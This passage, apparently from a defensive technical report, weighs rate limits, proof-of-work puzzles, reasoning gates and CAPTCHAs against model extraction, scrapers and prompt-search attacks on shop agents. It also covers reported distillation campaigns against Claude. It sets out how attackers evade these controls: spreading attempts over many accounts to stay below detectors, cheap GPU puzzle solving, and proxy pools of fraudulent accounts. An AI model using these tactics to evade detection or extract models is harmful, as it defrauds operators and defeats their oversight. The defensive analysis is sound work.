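Here n* is the number of votes for the winning class, n_i is the number for each other class, and erfc is a standard function that falls quickly from 1 towards 0. With 250 teachers and σ = 10, the values used for handwritten digits, a vote of 150 to 100 gives a chance of 0.02% and a vote of 130 to 120 gives 24%. The closer vote therefore has a much higher privacy cost.

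The system adds up these costs for each user and predicts, from records of honest use, what total an ordinary user would have reached after the same number of queries. It sets the solving time in proportion to 1.0075^x, where x is the difference between the two totals. Each extra 100 units roughly doubles the time, and 1,000 units multiply it by about 1,760. The system then sets the difficulty by looking up how many zero bits take that long to find. Because x is an absolute difference, a user whose queries reveal unusually little also gets harder puzzles, though Dziedzic and colleagues suggest an upper and a lower bound where honest users vary a lot.

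They had to change Hashcash for this. The version they started from counted zeros in hexadecimal digits, each worth four bits, so each additional zero multiplied the work by 16. Five zeros usually took less than a second, six could take 20 seconds or more, and seven took up to 511 seconds. They switched to counting zeros in bits, which gave them much finer control over the difficulty.

The tests compared ordinary users with attackers trying to train a copy of the model. Each figure in the table is the total time with puzzles divided by the total time without them.

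| Who sends the queries | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Small photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Knockoff: real images of other things | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| DataFree: artificial images | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |
| MixMatch: images like the training data | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |

According to the abstract, the system makes attackers do up to 100 times more computation and ordinary users at most twice as much. The increase for the Knockoff attack was more than 100-fold on two of the three datasets. But MixMatch, the most successful attack, had to do no more proof-of-work than an ordinary user. It needed 8,000 answers from the model and another 8,000 images without answers, and its copies of the model were between 91.7% and 99.5% accurate. The system requires more work for unusual queries, so an attacker who can collect ordinary ones avoids the increase.

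A second test, in the appendix, measured privacy cost with less computation, using only one model. An attacker who knew the exact privacy cost of each query picked the queries with the lowest cost from a set of unrelated images. Against the house-number model, the attacker spent only 16% more time than without puzzles and still made a copy that was 88.3% accurate. The same tactic failed on digits and small photos, where the time rose several hundredfold.

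Faster hardware would shrink even the large figures. Dziedzic and colleagues solved the puzzles with a Python program that, judging by their timings, computed roughly half a million to a million hashes a second. At that speed, the 21,283 seconds that Knockoff needed on digits equal 10 to 21 billion hashes, which an RTX 5090 could compute in less than a second. In a summary of their work, Dziedzic, Kaleem and Papernot mention charging more money for revealing queries as an alternative. That price would at least not depend on the attacker's hardware.

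### From image classifiers to language models

There seems to be no published test of hash puzzles, calibrated or not, guarding a language model. *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* (2022) explains why the calibration is hard to transfer even to other image models. It examines encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that customers use for their own purposes. An encoder gives no class probabilities for calculating a privacy cost, and almost any query might be legitimate, so there is no typical user to compare with. The paper concludes that a small puzzle for every query could still prevent flooding, but that its difficulty is hard to set precisely.

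Agents have both problems. A shop's customers ask many kinds of questions, and teachers can't simply vote on a paragraph of text. Training 50 or 250 language models as teachers would also be far too expensive for most operators. It is more practical to base the difficulty on a detector's score for the customer's recent traffic, though that score measures how unusual the traffic is, which is only a rough guide to what the answers reveal.

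In the closest later work, *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) try to protect websites from other people's agents, rather than agents from attackers. They reject hash puzzles because attackers with graphics cards or botnets solve them easily, and because some agents cannot run the solving software. They instead use puzzles that the visiting agent's language model has to solve. One easy example gives five clues, such as the ancient epic about the siege of Troy and the simplest geometric figure. The first letters of the answers (Iliad, stratification, line, ethnography, sociology) spell "isles". The website prepares the puzzles in advance and only has to compare the visitor's answer with a stored word.

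Solving these puzzles took up to 9.2 times the resources needed to make them. That ratio is small compared with a hash puzzle at d = 20, where the client computes about a million hashes and the server computes one. A browser agent got through the test website in two to five minutes, and an agent connected through the Model Context Protocol took 17 seconds. People took 11 minutes and only partly solved the puzzles. If a shop's honest customers are mostly people, these puzzles would block them and let agents through.

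### Clients that cannot take part

A web page can deliver the solver along with the puzzle, so a customer with a modern browser doesn't have to do anything. A program that calls the agent directly doesn't load a page, so its developer has to add a solver, and every request fails until then. For this reason, the Apigee guide assumes a dedicated client, such as a company's own mobile app. Tor requires software with the puzzle module at both ends, although the Tor Browser already includes it. A business customer may have nobody available to add a solver to its old ordering software.

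Some clients can run the solver but take too long. ALTCHA warns that a puzzle which takes less than a second on a new iPhone might take 30 seconds on a cheap Android phone. The slowest machine in its table, a small Amazon cloud function, needs 8 seconds for 100,000 hashes and would need about 84 seconds at d = 20. Many honest companies run their software on such functions, so a business customer can wait longer than someone with a budget phone.

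Other checks can replace the puzzle for these clients. Kumar and colleagues suggest letting people skip it if they prove their identity, for instance with a second login factor. Dwork and Naor similarly exempted a user's frequent correspondents. A shop could give business customers a key that replaces the puzzle and has its own token bucket. The bucket has to be small enough to stop a search by itself, because anyone who steals the key also skips the puzzle.

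## Whether the cost of a challenge deters attackers

A proof-of-work challenge deters an attacker if the computation costs more than the attack is likely to earn. If the attacker already pays for each request, the challenge also has to add a noticeable amount to that bill. An operator can check both conditions with a few multiplications.

### The price of ten thousand attempts

If an attacker can rent a processor core for $0.05 an hour, a challenge that keeps the core busy for one second costs about $0.000014, and 10,000 such challenges cost about $0.14.

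If the attacker also pays for the model, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, ten thousand attempts cost a total of $40 in tokens when each uses 500 input tokens and 100 output tokens. The challenges raise that bill by about a third of one percent. To double it, each challenge would have to take about 290 core-seconds, or 115 at the lower prices of Grok 4.7, where the same attempts cost $16.

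A challenge that long would keep honest customers waiting too long. In *Anubis*, Ormandy measured about two million SHA-256 hashes a second on a small machine that Google offers for free. At that speed, 290 core-seconds is enough for about 600 million hashes. The laptop browser from the earlier table would need over half an hour to compute them, and the Galaxy A14 more than four hours. An RTX 5090 would need about 0.02 seconds, so an attacker with a graphics card would still pay far less for the challenge than for the model.

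A challenge therefore matters mainly where access is free, as in a shop's public chat window. The operator pays for the model there, so the challenge may be the attacker's only cost per attempt. But solving the challenges for 10,000 attempts costs only $0.14. It would take 2.8 hours on one core, or under three minutes on 64 rented cores for the same price.

Challenges are no better at deterring bursts with the other two aims. At one core-second per exchange, a challenge would have added about $220 in processor time to the campaigns that Anthropic reported, which involved 16 million exchanges. An attacker who wants to run up the operator's bill can send one request that triggers forty calls and makes the agent read 860,000 tokens. Without caching, that costs the operator $3.44, about 250,000 times what the attacker pays for the challenge.

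Deterrence also depends on how much a successful attack is worth. Suppose an undeserved refund is worth $50 and, as in the running example, a series of 100 attempts succeeds 31% of the time. Each attempt is then worth 15.5 cents on average. A challenge that cost as much would take about 11,000 core-seconds, or three hours on one core. Even that would not stop every search, because the attacker can stop at the first success and pay for fewer than 100 attempts.

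### The same comparison for email

Laurie and Clayton estimated in 2004 that a spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day, including electricity and the network connection. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per message, the spammer had to send 20,000 messages a day to break even, so a puzzle that took 4.3 seconds per message would have removed the profit.

Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought puzzles could push the price back up to that level. About three in 100,000 recipients bought something, so at that price an advertiser needed a profit of $33 on each sale to break even. Some products earned more than that. A mortgage lead was worth $50, and one company sold fake medicine for $59.95 that cost $2.50 to make. A spammer who also wanted to earn a living had to send 2,000 messages a day at the higher price to break even. Limiting a machine to that number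 requires a puzzle that takes 43.2 seconds.

"'Proof-of-Work' Proves Not to Work" considers it more realistic that spammers would use other people's computers than their own. In early 2004, estimates of the number of machines infected by a single virus, MyDoom, ranged from half a million to three million. An infected machine could solve puzzles at low priority without its owner noticing. Spammers with a million such machines would have had to send 47,000 messages a day from each to maintain the spam volume of the time. The puzzle would have had to limit each machine to 250 messages a day to cut spam to 1% of legitimate email.

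Laurie and Clayton then compared these limits with honest use. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, not counting mailing lists. They assumed that spammers who bought their own machines would have hardware four times as fast as an honest sender's, the smallest gap claimed for any puzzle design of the time. They also examined one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider.

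| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer uses a million stolen machines |
|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed per machine per day | 2,000 | 250 |
| Puzzle time | 43.2 s | 346 s |
| Limit as a multiple of average honest use | 8 | 4 |
| Honest customers above the limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |

The daily figures understate the harm to customers, because spammers' machines run all day while many people switch theirs on shortly before sending their email. On hourly figures, the two limits would have inconvenienced 5% and 13% of customers. Laurie and Clayton concluded that a workable scheme needs a gap of many orders of magnitude between what honest users do and what attackers can do.

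The gap is smaller still for an attacker searching for a working prompt. A spammer needs thousands of deliveries a day to make a profit, but this attacker may need only one success. At 346 seconds per attempt, one stolen machine can make 250 attempts a day. In the running example, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is 47% by the exact Beta formula. The same puzzle would make an honest customer wait almost six minutes for every message.

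### Letting reputation set the difficulty

Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accept that no single difficulty suits everyone and propose two levels. New senders start with puzzles that take about 350 seconds. After 14 messages without detected spam, their puzzles drop to 10 seconds. If the filter flags a message as spam, the sender's next 14 messages need the hard puzzle again.

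Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. Spammers averaged 349 seconds per message and honest senders averaged 52, slightly above their 50-second limit for what an honest sender can bear. A penalty of 10 messages lowers the honest senders' average to about 41 seconds.

Their simulated averages closely match a simple formula:

average time = L + (H − L) × m × f / (1 + (m − 1) × f)

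L and H are the times the easy and hard puzzles take, m is the number of messages a penalty lasts, and f is the share of the sender's messages the filter flags. With f at 1% and m at 14, about 12% of an honest sender's messages need the hard puzzle, and these messages account for most of the 52 seconds.

The filter can miss a large share of spam and still slow spammers down. With a hard puzzle of 370 seconds, an easy one of 20 and a penalty of 10 messages, a spammer spends an average of 348 seconds on puzzles even when the filter catches only 60% of spam. False alarms do more damage than missed spam. With a hard puzzle of 350 seconds and no easy puzzle, honest senders spend an average of 32 seconds when the false-alarm rate is 1%, and almost no time when it is zero. A longer penalty makes false alarms more harmful. In one configuration, raising it from 10 messages to 20 added 30 seconds to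 the honest sender's average and less than half a second to the spammer's.

This is a serious problem for an agent, because its filter may flag some honest customers more often than a skilled attacker. The attacker from the earlier example has learned to write prompts that the filter flags 10% of the time, while the filter flags the security researcher's honest work 20% of the time. With puzzles of 10 and 350 seconds and a penalty of 10 messages, the attacker averages 189 seconds per message and the researcher 253.

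The proposal also treats every newcomer as a possible attacker. That made sense for email, where over 95% of messages from previously unseen addresses were malicious, according to figures that Liu and Camp cite. But most new accounts at a shop belong to honest customers, who would have to do 82 minutes of computing before their puzzles became easier.

Liu and Camp tested the scheme only in simulation and say their model ignores differences in speed between machines. A sender with a graphics card would solve the hard puzzle in a fraction of a second, unless the puzzle needed a lot of memory. Laurie and Clayton had already considered combining puzzles with lists of trusted senders and expected such combinations to be complex and fragile.

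### Anubis and the scrapers

The largest recent dispute over proof of work concerns scrapers, programs that download web pages in bulk, often to train language models. Websites can screen visitors with Anubis, an open-source program from the company Techaro. Help Net Security's *Anubis* (2025) explains that the visitor's browser solves a small puzzle and receives a pass that covers later requests. Anubis relies on the computation the puzzle requires, rather than on studying visitors' behaviour to identify bots. Techaro's challenge page, *Making sure you're not a bot!*, says the extra load is negligible for one visitor but adds up for a mass scraper.

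Ormandy estimated what a scraper would pay to get past Anubis on every site that uses it. By default, the hash must start with four hexadecimal zeros (a difficulty of d = 16), which takes 65,536 hashes on average. The pass then lasts seven days. Ormandy had no count of the sites that use Anubis, so he took the 11,508 people who had marked the project as a favourite on GitHub and assumed one site for each. A week's access to all of them takes 754 million hashes, or about six minutes on the free Google machine. At $0.05 a core-hour, that is half a cent. Even if there were a thousand times as many sites, the scraper would pay $5 a week.

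Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, compared the scraper's cost with the visitor's. He assumed that a program written for speed computes 50 million hashes a second and a browser 500,000, so the default puzzle takes the program 1.3 milliseconds and the browser 130. He estimated that a person notices a wait of one to five seconds, including page loading. Both speeds are rough guesses, and the program's is about 24 times what Ormandy measured. But they don't affect the comparison much, because a person's time is worth far more than a processor's. If a visitor values an hour at $20, each second of waiting costs 400 times as much as a core-second.

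Zakaria also estimated the total time lost. If people around the world solve ten million Anubis puzzles a day and lose two seconds on each, they lose about 230 person-years every year. He did not know the real number of puzzles, and also did the calculation for one million and 100 million a day.

Defenders of Anubis reply that a scraper can't use one pass for all its requests. NobodyNada, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, argued that scrapers keep changing their network address to avoid rate limits. Anubis ties each pass to an address, so a scraper has to solve a new puzzle each time it switches to a new one. In the same discussion, an operator reported serving more than a million requests to over 500,000 addresses.

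The reply corrects Ormandy's assumption, but the total cost is still under a dollar. Half a million default puzzles take 33 billion hashes. Ormandy's machine would finish them in 4.3 hours, for about 22 cents. At Zakaria's browser speed, the scraper would pay about 91 cents. The half-million addresses probably cost the scraper far more than the puzzles.

Yet some operators report that Anubis works. In *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, Brucker (2025) wrote that it greatly reduced the load on attacked servers. He also wrote that the puzzles take little computation and that he expected scrapers to start solving them once enough sites used Anubis. Many scrapers probably had no solver, so the puzzle stopped them regardless of how much computation it required. That protection lasts only until their developers add a solver.

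There are signs that some scrapers now solve the puzzles. Andy (2025), in *Anubis for Debian Server?*, pointed to news that scrapers had learned to solve Anubis puzzles, and mentioned that the code-hosting service SourceHut had tried Anubis and then switched to a tool that doesn't require JavaScript. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of the Linux kernel's websites, reported evidence of bots solving puzzles at difficulty 5 (d = 20). At difficulty 6 (d = 24), he found the site usable only for "extremely patient people". That fits the earlier table, in which d = 24 takes a laptop browser 55 seconds and a cheap phone seven minutes. One user replied that a puzzle on one of the kernel sites had once kept a laptop busy for more than three minutes.

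Techaro is more modest further down its challenge page, where it calls the puzzle a "good enough" placeholder that gives its developers time to find better ways of recognising automated browsers, so that likely honest visitors need not see the puzzle. Anubis has also moved towards Liu and Camp's idea. The project's release notes, *Weighs the soul of incoming HTTP requests to stop AI crawlers*, describe rules that add up signs of suspicion and set the difficulty from the total. Moderately suspicious browsers get difficulty 2, which takes 256 hashes on average, and extremely suspicious ones get difficulty 4. This spares honest visitors some waiting, but even the harder puzzle takes Ormandy's machine only 0.03 seconds.

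An agent's operator can expect similar relief from crude scripts, though perhaps for less time. A scraper that fails at one website can move on to the next, whereas someone who wants a refund from a particular shop has a good reason to add a solver. The operator can't copy the week-long pass, because an attacker could then solve one puzzle and make all 10,000 attempts, slowed only by the rate limit.

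### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out the photos that contain a traffic light. It seems to suit a shop whose customers are people, because attackers can't solve it with rented processors alone.

However, programs have become good at these puzzles. Kumar and colleagues cite specialised models that solve over 83% of puzzles from reCAPTCHA v2, Google's widely used CAPTCHA, and up to 94.25% of some types, such as street signs. General models that can read images now solve types of puzzle they have not seen before. Other programs solve the audio versions made for blind users. Companies also sell solving as a service, and some of them pay people to do it.

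A CAPTCHA can still cost an attacker more than a hash puzzle. If a general model needs 1,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens to solve one, each attempt costs half a cent at the prices above, as much as 360 core-seconds, and 10,000 attempts would cost an extra $50. A small specialised model could be much cheaper, though every failed solution adds to the cost. The amount would discourage someone attacking out of boredom more than someone who expects to collect a $50 refund.

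Image CAPTCHAs also shut out programs that work only with text, such as a business customer's ordering software or an agent that reaches the shop through a tool server. Blind customers need a non-visual alternative too, and attackers will use whichever version is easiest for them.

### What a challenge for agents would have to do

Kumar and colleagues set out four criteria for a challenge that slows other people's agents down:

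- **Asymmetry.** Making a challenge must be cheap, checking an answer must be almost instant, and solving the challenge must be expensive.
- **Scalability.** The operator must be able to produce billions of different challenges and to store and serve them at low cost.
- **Robustness.** The solver must have no cheap way around the work, such as a web search, a ready-made program or low-paid workers. The check must not give attackers a new way to harm the server.
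- **Compatibility.** The operator must be able to adjust the difficulty, and agents that handle only text must be able to take part.

Hash puzzles meet the first two criteria and partly meet the others. The server's check is simple and safe, but attackers with graphics cards or botnets can do the work cheaply. The difficulty is adjustable, but some agents cannot run the solving software. CAPTCHAs have the same two weaknesses, because programs and hired workers can solve them and text-only agents cannot see them.

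Kumar and colleagues then looked for a challenge that the agent's language model would have to solve by generating tokens, since every such agent has a language model and using it costs money. Existing puzzles were unsuitable. A logic puzzle is easy to make, but a free solver program can answer it. The server has to run a stranger's code to check a programming exercise. Experts have to write good mathematics and science problems, so the supply is small and models may have memorised the answers.

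### Making the client's model spend tokens

The reasoning gate, the paper's own design, is the word puzzle from the previous section, whose clues spell out a hidden word. The operator makes the puzzles in two stages.

1. **Collecting examples.** A language model writes a puzzle, and several models of different ability try to solve it. For a set of hard examples, only the strongest models should succeed. If weaker ones succeed as well, the software asks for a harder puzzle next, and if the strongest fail, for an easier one.
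2. **Filling the store.** The generating model receives these examples with randomly chosen words and fields of knowledge, and writes puzzles in large numbers. The random choices keep it from returning to its favourite words. Another model checks that each puzzle has a solution before the software stores it.

When an agent requests access, the server sends it a set number of puzzles at a chosen difficulty and admits it if enough answers match the stored words. This matching avoids the risk of an attacker manipulating a language model that judges the answers.

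Kumar and colleagues measured the asymmetry between writing and solving puzzles from the hardest set. They compared the tokens used to write a puzzle with the total that a model used to reach the right answer. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Models solving the puzzles | Tokens to make a puzzle | Most tokens to solve one | Highest ratio | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
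| Without reasoning | 430 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2,800 (Gemma 3-27B) | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Reasoning | 4,900 (o3-mini) | 46,000 (DeepSeek R1) | 9.2 | 6.4 |

The 9.2-fold ratio comes from the model that used the most tokens, on the hardest puzzles. In a separate test with puzzles of mixed difficulty, reasoning models used about 4,400 tokens per puzzle, slightly fewer than the 4,900 it took to make a hard one, and solved about half. The comparison is rough because easier puzzles may take fewer tokens to make, but it suggests the asymmetry could be small outside the hardest set.

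A reasoning gate costs an attacker much more money than a hash puzzle does. At $20 per million output tokens, 4,400 tokens cost about 9 cents and 46,000 cost 92 cents. If each of 10,000 attempts required one reasoning puzzle of mixed difficulty, the attacker would pay about $880, compared with $0.14 if each required a one-second hash puzzle. Kumar and colleagues compare tokens rather than dollars, on the grounds that providers' prices reflect commercial strategy as well as costs.

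Challenges also cost the operator money, since making one hard puzzle takes 49 times as many tokens as a 100-token answer from the agent. An attacker could try to exhaust the operator's budget by repeatedly requesting new puzzles without solving any. Reusing puzzles avoids that expense but lets an attacker save the answers. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that making the puzzles costs more than they would like, and expect large firms to offer stores of puzzles as a service.

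### Trials with people and agents

Kumar and colleagues put reasoning gates on a test website and on a tool server that used the Model Context Protocol. Ten people also tried the puzzles without help from a language model.

| Who tried to get in | Succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| People without internet access | 2 of 10 | 11 min 30 s |
| People with internet access | 6 of 10 | 11 min |
| Browser agent using o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 2 min 35 s |
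| Browser agent using o3 | 10 of 10 | 4 min 50 s |
| Agent on the tool server, o3-mini | 10 of 10 | 30 s |
| Agent on the tool server, o3 | 10 of 10 | 17 s |

They take the human results as evidence that attackers could not hire cheap workers to solve the puzzles, but a hired worker could paste the puzzle into a chatbot. The results are more useful as a warning to operators with human customers, most of whom would give up on the puzzles.

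The times show that the puzzle delays agents but doesn't stop them. An attacker who runs a hundred agents in parallel waits 17 seconds in total. The number of tokens used still rises with every session, so an operator who wants to limit an attacker's search has to require a new puzzle for each attempt or small group of attempts.

Kumar and colleagues also tested attackers who prepare a model for the puzzles in advance. Showing a model many solved puzzles raised its accuracy by three to five percentage points. Training it on such puzzles had mixed results, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 37% to 34%. All four models in this test were small or had no reasoning step, so it provides little evidence about an attacker with a strong reasoning model and a large budget. Kumar and colleagues leave that question open.

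### What newer models do to the result

The strongest models in these tests were o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from the first half of 2025. Newer models have overtaken all the models tested, so the measured costs no longer reflect what an attacker would pay now.

Newer models may solve the puzzles with fewer failed tries. DeepSeek R1 solved only 37% of the mixed puzzles, at about 5,000 tokens each, and the 46,000 tokens it needed for a hard one probably include several wrong answers. A model that usually succeeded on its first try at 5,000 tokens would bring the ratio close to one. The test results are mixed, though. On easy puzzles, o3 used 4,430 tokens and the weaker o3-mini used 6,250, but on medium puzzles o3 used slightly more than o3-mini.

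The operator can use newer models too, to write harder puzzles with fewer mistakes. Of 100 puzzles from GPT-4o, 46 had no solution, compared with 4 from o3-mini and none from o3. But harder puzzles shut out honest customers whose agents run on small models. On the hard examples, o3 solved 30% while GPT-4o and o3-mini solved none. An operator would need to repeat the measurements with current models writing and solving the puzzles, and again whenever a much better model appeared.

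A fee would avoid most of this. An honest business customer whose agent solves a mixed puzzle pays its model provider about 9 cents, and the shop receives nothing. If the customer already has an account and a way to pay, the shop could charge the 9 cents itself, perhaps as a deposit that it returns after an ordinary session. A better model or a faster graphics card would not lower the fee for an attacker, though an attacker using a stolen account would pass the charge on to its owner.

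## Slow attacks and attacks spread over many accounts

All three controls work best against a single client that sends many requests quickly. An attacker who spreads thousands of attempts over weeks, or over many accounts, can avoid producing a burst on any one account. Other attacks need so few attempts on the agent that the operator has almost nothing to slow down.

### The bucket bound for many accounts

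Every account has its own bucket, so an attacker with K accounts can spend K times the single-account maximum of B + r × T permits in a time T. If each attempt uses one permit, the attempt budget is at most

N = K × (B + r × T)

The operator sets the burst size B and the request rate r, but the attacker chooses the number of accounts K and the duration of the attack T. A limit of 200 requests a day per account still allows 73,000 in a year, and a second account doubles that.

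The table assumes that each account makes 200 attempts a day at a steady pace. The third column gives the chance that an attacker reaches a randomly chosen goal by working on it all day. These values come from applying the exact Beta formula to the running example, in which 100 attempts reach 31% of goals.

| Accounts | Attempts in one day | Chance of success in one day | Time to 10,000 attempts |
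|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 43% | 50 days |
| 5 | 1,000 | 67% | 10 days |
| 10 | 2,000 | 75% | 5 days |
| 50 | 10,000 | 87% | 1 day |
| 500 | 100,000 | 95% | 2.4 hours |

The table ignores the permits in each full bucket at the start. These matter more as the number of accounts grows, because all the buckets are available at once. With B = 20, 500 accounts hold 10,000 permits before any refill, so the time in the last row could fall from hours to minutes. An operator can remove most of that reserve by starting new accounts with only a few permits.

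Tightening the limit on each account becomes impractical as an attacker adds accounts. To hold an attacker with 50 accounts to 100 attempts a day, the shop would have to limit every customer to two messages a day. A single bucket shared by all customers would cap the total regardless of the number of accounts, but an attacker could empty it and lock everybody out. A shared limit works better for rare actions. If the shop normally issues 30 refunds a day, a ceiling of 60 across all accounts limits the loss and rarely inconveniences customers.

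An attacker can multiply a per-account budget in the same way. If the shop gives each free account $1 of model use a day, an attacker with 1,000 accounts can cost it $1,000 a day without exceeding any account's budget.

### What a detector sees in fifty quiet accounts

In the earlier example, a business customer's software sends λ = 0.4 messages a minute, and an attacker who adds a messages a minute begins to stand out after about 9 × λ / a² minutes. Now suppose the attacker has stolen K accounts of this kind and divides A extra messages a minute evenly among them. Each account carries only A / K of the extra traffic, so the time becomes

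w ≈ 9 × λ × K² / A²

By then the attacker has made A × w attempts, which is 9 × λ × K² / A. With A = 0.2, a single account stands out after 90 minutes and 18 attempts. Ten accounts stand out after about six days and 1,800 attempts, and fifty after 156 days and 45,000 attempts. The number of attempts before detection grows with the square of the number of accounts. (The formula slightly favours the attacker, because a detector that watches fifty accounts has fifty chances to notice one of them. Bursty honest traffic, on the other hand, would make detection slower.)

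Counting everyone's messages together doesn't help much. If the shop has 1,000 such customers, they send 400 messages a minute and the attacker adds 0.05% to the total. By the same calculation, the increase would take about two months to detect, and an ordinary sale would increase traffic by far more.

Rare events are easier to notice in a total across accounts than in any single account. Suppose a smaller shop receives 5,000 honest messages a day and its safety filter flags 1% of them, or about 50. An attacker then sends one message from each of 50 accounts, and the filter flags 45. No account has more than one flag, which is weak evidence against any of them, but the shop's daily total has nearly doubled. Under the Poisson model, honest traffic alone would produce that many flags less than once in a million days. Counting flags works only for prompts that the filter catches.

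Prompt similarity is harder to use for detection when an attack is spread over many accounts. If 30 accounts each send one rewording of the same request, no account's window contains a close pair from the attack. A window of 10,000 prompts from all customers contains 435 such pairs, but also about 500,000 pairs of prompts from honest users that pass the same cutoff. The detector would have to search for a tight cluster of near-identical prompts instead of measuring the overall share of close pairs.

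### Challenges charge for volume at any pace

Spreading an attack over time or over many accounts does not reduce the total price of proof of work, which depends only on how many challenges the attacker solves and how hard they are. Ten thousand one-second challenges cost about $0.14 in processor time, whether the attacker solves them in an hour or over fifty days, and from one account or from fifty.

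Proof-of-work puzzles already cost too little to deter anyone, and they don't have to delay a slow attack either. An attacker who makes 200 attempts a day has 432 seconds between attempts, and one processor core could spend all of that time on a puzzle without slowing the search. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would cost $60, while an honest customer given the same puzzle would wait about seven minutes for each answer.

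Varying the puzzle's difficulty also helps the slow attacker. If difficulty depends on load, as in the Tor Project's scheme, a slow attack may never raise it. If the shop sets difficulty from a detector's score, accounts whose behavior stays close to normal get the easiest puzzle or none.

### Anthropic's account of three copying campaigns

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on answers from Claude. Developers routinely train weaker models on the output of their own stronger ones, a technique called distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services that resell access through large pools of fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When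 Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities it sought | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
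| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched its public product plans |

Moonshot's campaign used hundreds of accounts of several types, which made it harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

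Most of these signs appear only when an operator compares accounts. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, are strong evidence of copying.

Anthropic responded with classifiers to detect copying patterns and tools to detect coordination across accounts. It also shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters had used most. It was also developing changes to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The post gives no figures for how well these measures work.

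Altogether, over 16 million exchanges came through about 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged more than 3,400 each, while the others averaged about 560. Even within one campaign, a few accounts may have sent most of the traffic.

Anthropic also doesn't give the duration of the campaigns. The average account's 670 exchanges would be 96 a day over a week, which many daily limits would restrict, but fewer than four a day over six months. Even a strict limit might not have achieved much, because 24,000 accounts with 100 requests a day each can collect 16 million answers in a week. It would also have been difficult to detect the copying from one account's history. The copying detector that Liu and colleagues tested compares windows of 1,500 queries, and the average account sent fewer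 than half that many.

### Later campaigns, with dates

Newer accusations include how long the copying lasted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes copying by seven Chinese companies since the February post. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* gives the figures from a letter Anthropic sent to two US senators in June. The last column of the table shows exchanges per account per day.

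| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | 13 |
| Alibaba, from the June letter | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 45 days | 26 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | 280 |
| Alibaba at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | up to 860 |

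A cap of 200 a day would not have affected the average account in the first three rows. Zhipu would have needed about 390 accounts instead of 273. Alibaba would have needed 15,000 at its peak, fewer than the letter says it had already used. Bans also had a limited effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A detector that looks for unnatural queries will find little in this traffic, because real people wrote the queries for their own purposes. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought records of conversations with Claude from intermediaries that had logged them. Controls on incoming traffic cannot stop a buyer of records, because the buyer sends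 no requests for those answers.

Smaller campaigns are even easier to spread out. Lawfare mentions an attack on Google's Gemini that involved 100,000 queries. Fifty accounts, each capped at 200 queries a day, could send that many in ten days.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI jointly issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a warning that names six firms and describes how they spread requests over several providers so that no single provider sees the whole campaign. The pace varied widely, with thousands to millions of queries per subject area over days to months, according to ITmedia's summary of the warning, *「中国AIがClaudeやGPTから数十億トークン抽出」 米当局が暴いた「知識蒸留」の実態*.

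Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, which include round-the-clock use without idle periods, new subscriptions that quickly reach maximum use, and coordinated behaviour across pools of accounts. Round-the-clock use is weak evidence by itself, because an honest company's software may also run day and night. The agencies also advise providers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, but an honest customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

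### How far to trust these accounts

The traffic figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for restricting chip exports to China. Its February post includes no logs that an outsider could check. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September findings and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours.

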